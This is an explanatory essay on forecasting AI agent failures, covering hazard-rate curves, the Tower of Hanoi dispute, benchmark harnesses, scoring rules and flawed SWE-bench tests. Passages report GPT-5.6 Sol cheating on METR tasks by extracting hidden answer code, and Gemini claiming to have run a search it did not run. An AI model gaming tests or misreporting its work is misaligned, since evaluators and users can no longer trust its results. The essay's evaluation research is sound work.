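The results for people already looked different. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, the 12-hour success rate would be about 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) People may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord pointed out that the data also mix people of different ability. The stronger ones would keep the average up on long tasks even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

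### Hazard rates that decline

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested the assumption on METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. This persuaded Ord, who in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) gave up his earlier hypothesis. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

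The table compares the curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's formula with b = 1.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

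If the hazard declines during a task, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than Ord first predicted. The Weibull curve and METR's curve are nearly the same from one hour to four, so results in that range can hardly distinguish them. They differ greatly at very high reliability. The fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible in advance. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, so neither curve gives a dependable forecast for a user who needs that reliability.

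The change also weakens the argument about causes. METR's data show success rates on tasks of different lengths, not when an agent goes wrong during a task. A declining hazard could mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in his first essay.

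Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on one kind of task and 20 minutes on another, and a test contains equal numbers of both at every length. Its average success rate is 48% at one hour, 36% at two and 25% at four. This looks like a declining hazard rate, although the rate is constant for each kind of task. At four hours, the agent fails half the tasks of the easier kind and nearly all of the harder kind. A forecaster who could distinguish the two kinds would predict its results much better than one who knew only the length.

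Better models have had lower hazard rates at all task lengths, with little change in k. This fits an argument in the web version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If the horizons for every success rate double at the same pace, the whole curve stretches and the hazard rate falls by the same factor at every length. For people, k is about 0.37, so a person with the same one-hour horizon as the agent would succeed at 31% of four-hour tasks, compared with the agent's 20%, but at only 66% of 15-minute tasks, compared with the agent's 74%.

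Ord also made a prediction that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so he was quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value. Its estimated k turned out to be similar to that of other agents. He says he is puzzled, and that the data for any one model are noisy.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. Puzzles allow a cleaner test, because the rules can stay the same while the solution gets longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all now out of date. It reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which differed between models.

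The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the puzzles. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

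Even a very reliable model would fail at large puzzles if it made independent mistakes and never corrected them. The table shows how often a model would finish if it got 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

A fall to zero therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped reasoning. But some of Apple's results were worse than this calculation predicts. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* reports that Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight disks. An extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a model that solves 80% of puzzles with seven disks should solve about 64% with eight. DeepSeek-R1's results fit the calculation better. It solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks,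 which would imply about 3% with nine, and its success rate did collapse at nine.

The position of the first mistake is stronger evidence against a constant error rate. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for twelve disks are the same as the shortest solution for ten, so the moves were no harder. Unless the model was attempting a different solution, something about the larger puzzle must have made it less reliable from the start.

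Shojaee and colleagues reported two other surprising results. As puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, despite being mostly far below the 64,000-token limit. Accuracy also did not improve when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle, so that the model only had to follow it.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote, is the best-known reply and appeared within days. It makes three main objections. The first is that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Models also sometimes stopped deliberately, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

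The second objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Apple's tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which are impossible to solve.

To test the third objection, Lawsen asked several models not to list the moves for 15 disks but to write a short program that prints them. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but he ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy reliably. The task was also easier than the original, because the program is equally short for any number of disks and was probably in the training data. The test shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves.

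In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution has 127 or 255 moves and easily fits into the output. The first mistake typically came well before the end. Lawsen also acknowledges that most models collapsed well below the output limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a solution. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B broke the rules at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle and claimed to have finished at move 63, less than halfway through the shortest solution.

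*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. This kept every answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to have trouble at four disks. Their moves were usually legal, but they moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

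The same researchers repeated the River Crossing test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves are legal. The revised experiments partly support both sides, since output limits don't account for the Hanoi failures but a long solution doesn't necessarily make a puzzle hard.

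Marcus considers Apple's result a serious blow to language models, but he concedes that many people would also fail with eight disks. He answers that people invented computers to be more reliable than themselves at such work. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but human limits matter if the failure is supposed to prove that a system can't reason. For predicting failures, the useful finding is that models of that time became unreliable at around eight disks when they had to write out every move. Applying that threshold to a newer model, or to one that can run code, would require testing it again.

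### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The Hanoi results don't show whether the models failed to find a plan or failed to carry one out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model has all the knowledge it needs, and every turn is equally hard except that the conversation keeps getting longer.

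If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Models with the last two accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one could handle tasks ten times as long. A small improvement on short benchmarks can therefore mean a large improvement on long tasks.

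In the experiment, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error when it answered without a chain of thought. The error rate rose as the task went on. A constant rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first step.

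Sinha and colleagues considered whether models get worse simply because the text they have to process gets longer, or because they see their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Since the length was the same, the earlier mistakes must have caused the extra errors.

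The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token prediction. A model trained to write plausible continuations of a text may continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, although they could complete more steps.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, and they could also do many more steps within a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are a year or more old, so the figures are probably too low for today's best systems. The prediction that an agent's mistakes will lead it to make more mistakes applies best to models that answer directly. Users can test it by giving the model a history in which the mistakes have been corrected.

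Sinha and colleagues found a rising error rate as models worked through one repetitive task, whereas Hamilton found a declining hazard by comparing agents' success across tasks of different lengths and kinds. Both results can be true if agents become less reliable during some tasks while the longest tasks in METR's collection are easier, minute for minute, than the shorter ones. METR's agents can also run code and notice when it doesn't work, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes.

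Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study knew the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed to carry it out fully. Apple's finding that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help fits this view, because the models would already have known what to do. Their view doesn't explain why the first mistake came earlier with twelve disks than with ten, when the answer contained no previous errors that could have caused it.

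### Consistent and erratic failures

Two agents that each fail half the time can fail in different ways. One may fail at random, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If a user can recognise a correct result, three attempts reduce the failure rate to one in eight. The other may always solve the same half of the tasks and never the rest, so retrying doesn't help. A forecaster can say exactly which tasks will fail only in the second case.

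In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 still failed on long puzzles when chance was removed from its choice of tokens. Models normally choose each token partly by chance, and one wrong token can spoil a long calculation, so critics suggested that unlucky choices had caused the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran the model at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token. If unlucky choices had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, the model collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with random choices. The most probable continuation was wrong, and random choices had sometimes led the model to a correct solution.

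Voting among several answers is another way to remove random mistakes. Sinha and colleagues combined the outputs of repeated runs, but this did not improve results as much as using a larger model did. This suggests that small models differ from large ones in more than how often they make random mistakes.

Neither result shows that failures on long tasks are always consistent. In the authentication task described earlier, GLM-5.2 failed erratically, in only some of its attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed consistently, in all of them. A time horizon doesn't show this difference, because a 50% success rate at a given length can come from erratic failures, consistent failures or a mixture. Reporting the results of repeated attempts separately for each task would show it.

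### Length and what comes with it

Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. They may involve more decisions, rarer knowledge, or results that depend on one another. If these features cause the failures, a forecast based on length will be wrong for long, simple tasks and for short, complicated ones.

In Apple's tests, Claude was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle with 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude may have seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the internet. Lawsen points instead to the number of choices, since a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search through many possibilities.

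The benchmark in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when a physician revises a diagnosis after another test. A program generates the problems and records their structure. In one of the twelve tasks, the model reads a set of rules and conflicting arguments and decides whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided. The problems come in 15 levels, and higher levels generally have longer chains of inference, more attacks on arguments and more distractions.

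Success fell as the level rose. GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 45.2% on the five lowest levels to 16.0% on the five highest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88.1% to 76.5%. When level was the only predictor, higher levels were associated with lower success in 11 of the 12 tasks. When the researchers added the recorded features of each problem, such as the number of attackers and the length of the inference chain, level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks.

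One would expect this if the level number were only a label for those features, but it doesn't prove that level has no effect of its own. The features rise together, so the analysis can't separate their effects well, and the estimates are imprecise. For the task with the claims, for instance, the estimated effect of level shrank by more than half, but the range of plausible values still included the original estimate.

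A problem in the same task can be long because it asks about many claims or because a single claim depends on a long chain of inferences. Longer chains went with lower accuracy per claim in 19 of the 20 model configurations that Deveci and colleagues analysed, but asking about more claims did not lower accuracy per claim in any of them. The number of dependent steps, which is part of the task structure, therefore predicted errors better than the number of claims did.

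More claims still make a perfect result less likely, because all the answers have to be right. The usual calculation exaggerates this effect because it assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, a model that judges each claim correctly 90% of the time should get all of ten claims right in 35% of problems. Deveci and colleagues did this calculation with each model's actual accuracy and compared the prediction with the share of problems the model solved. In 45 of the 47 cases where a model solved any problems, it solved more than predicted. The errors were concentrated in certain problems, either because those problems were harder or because one wrong judgement led to others.

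The study doesn't include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models, and its problems are mostly symbolic, so the result may not carry over to METR's programming tasks. The study does suggest a better test of the length account. A researcher could generate pairs of problems that have the same number of claims, attackers and distractions, and differ only in the number of inferences that depend on one another.

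## Why predicted failures are hard to state precisely

A pair of tasks that differ in only one feature makes a good test, but it settles a prediction only if the forecaster has also said which system will attempt the tasks, what counts as success, which other tasks the prediction covers, and how often they expect the system to fail. If the forecaster leaves any of these open, the same result can count for or against the prediction.

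### Naming the system

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. On the day of the model's release, a prediction that it would fall far short of a full score would therefore have been right for the first harness and wrong for the second.

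The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
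|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. When both are measured at "high" effort, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. Effort also mattered far more in the Standard harness than in the other, so a prediction that Astra will fail without long reasoning would hold only for the Standard harness.

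ARC Prize defends both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

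The harness can also make it easy to misjudge the cause of a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but anyone who had blamed the low score on an inability to learn from experience would have overlooked that the harness was deleting much of that experience. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the Strands harness, compared with an official 30.16%, though this is a vendor's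 report about its own product.

Even a product name and a setting may not identify a system for long. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) asked consumer chat services the car-wash question once per setting. Grok 4.3 answered wrongly in its default mode and correctly in its two other modes. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after the company updated it. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be luck. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that continuous updates can prevent even the original researchers from repeating an experiment. He is criticising claims that language models have made scientific discoveries, but claims that a model fails have the same problem.

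A prediction that "current models" will fail must also specify whether all of them will fail or only some. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on 193 human-written puzzles. Of these, 91.2% were solved by at least one model and 25.9% by all nine. That leaves 65.3% that some models solved and others didn't, so saying that current AI can't solve one of these puzzles is true of some leading models and false of others.

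### Deciding what counts as success

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

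As an illustration, the last column below applies METR's curve to a 16-hour task, with a steepness of 1. METR did not report this result.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance of success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 82% |
| as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 94% |

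A prediction that the model would fail most 16-hour tasks would be right under the first rule, METR's usual one, and wrong under the other two. The usual rule makes sense for a user who wants the work done properly, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had not cheated. Leaving out the attempts with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the interval for the first is so wide that the prediction would remain in doubt even under the usual rule.

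It can also be unclear whether a refusal counts as a predicted failure. The June 2025 post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a repeat of Apple's Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the puzzle had too many moves to work through, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote down a wrong solution without reasoning about it. This confirms a prediction that the model won't produce a correct list of moves, but not a prediction that it doesn't know how to find one.

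People sometimes disagree about whether a model succeeded even when its answer is right. In his 2025 essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala asked several models for the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. The right answer is 15 moves, but GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it minimal. Readers reported that o1 and o3 had found the right answer by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same kind of search and claimed to have run it, but answered 23. Another reader got the right answer from o4-mini but suspected that it had also used a program, and wondered whether that fully counted. Sotala replied that anything that gives the right result counts. Someone who had predicted that models can't keep track of the pieces without a program would have to reject that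 rule.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. For example, someone might predict that GPT-5.4 handles unstated conditions better than the open model Qwen3-32B. In the matched pairs of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was right in 92% of cases where the condition applied, and Qwen3-32B in 90%. But averaged over both versions of each pair, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 80.5% and Qwen3-32B's was 82.6%. Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but the same change of score moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth among ten models.

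### Saying which tasks count

Every task belongs to many task families at once, so whether a prediction holds depends partly on how broadly it describes the task. The car-wash question is about washing a car, but it is also about an object that has to be at the destination, an unstated condition, and common sense. On their first set of prompts, Li and colleagues found an average accuracy of 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, and between 81.7% and 93.3% for other types of hidden condition. A prediction of frequent failure would look accurate for the first type but inaccurate for hidden conditions in general.

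Words such as "novel" can't specify which tasks a prediction covers, because a forecaster can decide that afterwards. The forecaster can call a task novel if the model fails, and say that something similar must have been in the training data if it succeeds. Mossel points out that outsiders can't search that data, and that even with access they might miss the same content in another wording or language. A researcher who commented on Sotala's essay had looked for a principled way to tell what is out-of-distribution for a model that has absorbed much of human knowledge, but hadn't found one.

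A forecaster can also reinterpret the phrase "requires reasoning" after seeing the results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, which keep the form of the original but have a different answer. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the well-known solution. Most people would have said beforehand that the originals require reasoning. A forecaster who had predicted that models would fail on them could now reply that they only required memory. That may well be true, but it is a fair defence only if the forecaster had said in advance how to tell puzzles that require reasoning from those that only require memory, for instance by whether the correct answer differs from the famous one.

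### Always, usually or more often

"The model fails this task" can mean that it always fails, that it usually fails, or that it fails more often than on a matched task. In Wunderlich's poll, GLM-4.7 got the car-wash question wrong on a single run and then right in 6 of 10 further runs. The poll's standard was ten correct answers out of ten, which a model that is right 93% of the time would miss about half the time, since 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48.

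How often a model fails also depends on how it is prompted. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question with six prompts, running 20 trials of each. One prompt raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 85%. Describing the model's role left it at 0%, adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked gave 30%, and combining everything gave 100%. Depending on the prompt, it would therefore be correct to predict that the model always fails this question or that it never does.

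A prediction also needs an end date, and forecasters can't assume that later models will keep every ability of earlier ones. *Puzzling-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 112 of the 127 puzzles that Opus 4.8 had solved, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 118 of the 131 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. The older models may have solved some puzzles by luck, which would explain part of the loss. Still, a forecaster who stops predicting failure on a task after one success may be wrong about the next version.

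### Turning a vague claim into a test

The blog post *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) makes a typical broad claim, that language models respond badly to prompts "unlike or even slightly different from what they trained on". It then describes a chat with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, about a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap starting places. A forecaster could turn that example into a test in six steps.

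1. Name the system. The claim is about language models in general, so the forecaster might pick GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort on a given date. The harness should not let it run code, because a program could easily keep track of the pieces.
2. Replace "slightly different" with a recipe. A program plays random legal games of 20 moves, half from the usual starting position and half from the swapped one. The model receives the starting position and the moves, and has to give the final board.
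3. Define success. The program checks the answer, and every square has to be right. A refusal counts as a failure.
4. Derive the expected error from the reason. If the model relies on its memory of ordinary chess, it should often put a knight where a bishop belongs, or the reverse.
5. State the strength. With 200 games of each kind, the model's accuracy should be at least 20 points lower from the swapped position, and a gap below 10 points refutes the prediction. If the true accuracies were 90% and 70%, chance would shift the measured gap by only about 8 points either way.
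6. Set a limit in time. The prediction covers OpenAI's flagship models up to the end of 2027, and each test uses new games.

The forecaster can now be wrong, but the prediction is much narrower. If the gap turned out to be 3 points, a defender of the original claim could say that chess is an exception, or even that the swapped position isn't unfamiliar, since it is one of the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that grandmasters play. The second objection doesn't apply to the rewritten prediction, which compares a very common starting position with a rare one and doesn't require the rare one to be new.

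### Failures that disappear after publication

Once someone publishes a precise example of a failure, developers know what to fix. When DeepSeek R1 stopped failing the car-wash question, Horrocks could not tell whether the company had trained the model on it or had improved the model for unrelated reasons. The model may have learned only the answer to that question and still have the underlying weakness.

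Sotala concludes that later success on his simple examples "will provide zero evidence" that language models can become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can cope with new problems about as broadly as people can. He thinks training on the examples would remove the errors but not the underlying problem, which is that what models learn on one task carries over poorly to others.

A small calculation shows when this is right. Suppose you think it 70% likely that the weakness remains, and a new model then succeeds on a published example. If its developer has trained it on that example, it would succeed whether or not the weakness remained, so the 70% should not change. Now suppose the model faces a fresh instance instead, on which it has a 30% chance of success if the weakness remains and a 90% chance if it has gone. After one success, the probability that the weakness remains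 is

0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.44.

Five independent successes would lower it to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that "zero evidence" is correct only for examples that developers have probably trained on.

The obvious objection to Sotala's claim is that it is untestable if success on his examples can't count against it while every new failure counts in its favour. The researcher who commented on the essay said people have often declared some failure a sign that language models can't reach AGI, only for new models to succeed a few months later. Sotala answered that he expected models to go on showing puzzling deficiencies in important tasks that nobody had explicitly trained them on, and that he was not predicting permanent failure on any particular task.

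He named some things that would change his mind, including a return to the earlier rate at which generalisation improved with model size. He had been 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, and he lowered this to 30% at most after a discussion with readers. He is therefore open to argument, but almost any system, however good, could have "puzzling deficiencies" in unnamed tasks.

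Generating new instances by the same method makes the test usable again for one family of problems. For the sliding puzzle, a program could generate new boards with different pieces and find the shortest solution to each, and the forecaster could state an expected success rate for a model without tools. A model that had learned only the published board would fail. However, a developer could train a model on thousands of boards from the same program and remove the weakness for that whole family of puzzles without affecting performance on any other family.

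Readers of *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) disagree about how often success on a famous test reflects broader ability. One argues that labs put so much effort into a famous test that success on it stops indicating broader ability. The essay's author replies that models learn the whole category a problem represents, and guesses that there are only a few dozen such categories. To decide between these views, a forecaster would have to name several other families of problems before the failure is fixed, such as packing boxes or planning a bus route, and say how much each should improve if the underlying weakness is gone. Those predictions would also make it possible to show that Sotala's claim is wrong.

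### Broad and narrow predictions

The dispute over Apple's study includes a very narrow prediction and a very broad one. The narrow prediction is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will almost never solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks if it has to write out every move without tools. Anyone with access to the model can test this in an afternoon, but few people need to know the result, because the model is out of date and a short program solves the puzzle. The broad prediction is Marcus's statement that reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably". It would be useful to everyone who gives a model an unfamiliar task, but only if they could tell which tasks lie beyond the distribution and how many failures make a model unreliable.

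Evidence for the narrow claim lends little support to the broad one. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues, in response to Shojaee and colleagues, that a limit on carrying out thousands of steps by hand is very different from an inability to reason in general. According to the post, anyone who claims a fundamental limit should have a strong empirical trend or an applicable theorem, explain why models nevertheless do so well at tasks such as writing code, and give a reason to expect the limit to persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it.

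A broad claim with clear terms is easier to refute than a narrow one because it rules out more. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games. This expectation covered a whole class of games and every future system. It was also precise, because ARC Prize had recorded the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than that median on 96% of the levels, so the expectation was wrong for at least one system.

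Most forecasters can't define a broad family that clearly, so it is probably better to start from a narrow recipe and widen it in stages. The prediction that models overlook that an object needs to be at the destination already covers many cases besides car washes, including tyre shops and petrol stations. Widening it to include closed shops would have made it more useful to people running errands, but the models Li and colleagues tested rarely overlooked that a shop was closed.

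## Testing predictions on benchmarks and in real use

A forecaster who has named a system, a recipe and an expected success rate can test the prediction on a benchmark or against records of real use. A benchmark built for the purpose lets the forecaster control the tasks, while records of real use show whether the failure occurs in work that people want done. Both can mislead, because benchmarks can contain faulty tasks and leaked answers, and users choose which tasks to give the system and which failures to report.

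### A test procedure

Most of the studies described so far follow some of these steps, but none seems to follow all of them.

1. **Register the prediction.** Before running the system, publish the recipe, the expected success rate for each kind of task, the scoring rule, and the result that would refute the prediction.
2. **Generate fresh instances.** A program should write them after registration, so that no developer can have trained on them. Trial runs to set the difficulty need separate instances and have to come before registration.
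3. **Check that the instances are solvable.** Compute each answer in two independent ways, and have people solve a sample using only the text that the model will see. Golsefid accepted an altered mathematics problem only if automatic checks confirmed that its numbers and answer had not changed or, for deliberately unanswerable problems, that it really had no answer. In all, 4,473 problems passed. Some of these checks relied on language models, which is a reason to have people look at a sample too.
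4. **Build matched pairs.** Measure the feature that is supposed to differ instead of trusting the generator. Golsefid asked for alterations at five levels of strength, but classified most of them by how much the text had actually changed.
5. **Fix the system and its elicitation.** Record the model version, harness, reasoning effort, tools, output limit and number of attempts. In the terminal tasks of Suvarna and colleagues, Tmax-9B succeeded in 55% of single attempts on TBLite, but solved 84% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Extra attempts help a user only if someone can recognise the good one. Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the tasks at least once, but when it had to pick the best of its own 32 attempts, its choice was correct for only 54%.
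6. **Score against simple baselines.** These should include the system's average success rate, the length of the task, and a single rating of difficulty, which on new benchmarks did nearly as well as all of ADeLe's scales.
7. **Repeat on models released later.** Use new instances from the same program, and run an older open model on them as well. If the older model's score changes, the new instances are probably easier or harder than the old ones. Golsefid compares each model with its own results on unaltered problems, so that a weak model doesn't look sensitive to a change merely because it is weak.

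### A worked example

The earlier prediction about GPT-6 Astra gave expected success rates of 90% for chess from the usual starting position and 70% for chess with knights and bishops swapped. To compare the two fairly, the forecaster can pair each swapped game with a usual one that has the same number of captures, so that both boards have the same number of pieces.

The number of games depends on how far chance could move the measured gap. Its standard error is

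SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and n is the number of games of each kind. With 50 games of each kind, the standard error is 7.7 points, and a true gap of 20 points would come out below 10, which would wrongly refute the prediction, in about one test in ten. With 200 of each, the standard error is 3.9 points and this would happen in about one test in 200.

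The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, then measures how good the forecasts were for single games. If the true chance of success is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't influence the first term, and the second is zero only if p equals q. Statisticians call such a rule proper, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Counting a forecast as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50% is not proper, since it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

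Suppose Astra gets 182 of 200 usual games right (91%) and 136 of 200 swapped ones (68%).

| Forecast | Usual games | Swapped games | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Same rate for every game | 80% | 80% | 0.163 |
| The registered prediction | 90% | 70% | 0.150 |
| An exaggerated version | 99% | 30% | 0.225 |

These results are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The 23-point gap confirms the prediction, but using the theory lowers the score only from 0.163 to 0.150, because most swapped games succeed too. The exaggerated version predicts the right direction but scores worse than predicting an 80% chance of success for every game.

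### Tests that reject correct answers

Checking that a task can be solved matters because a faulty task can look just like a failure of the model. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test for coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the model the project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and the model has to write a fix. The model succeeds only if its fix passes hidden tests.

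OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

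The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still a lot compared with the roughly 95 problems left unsolved by the best score at the time, 80.9%. Anyone looking for a common cause of those failures would have been studying many broken tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

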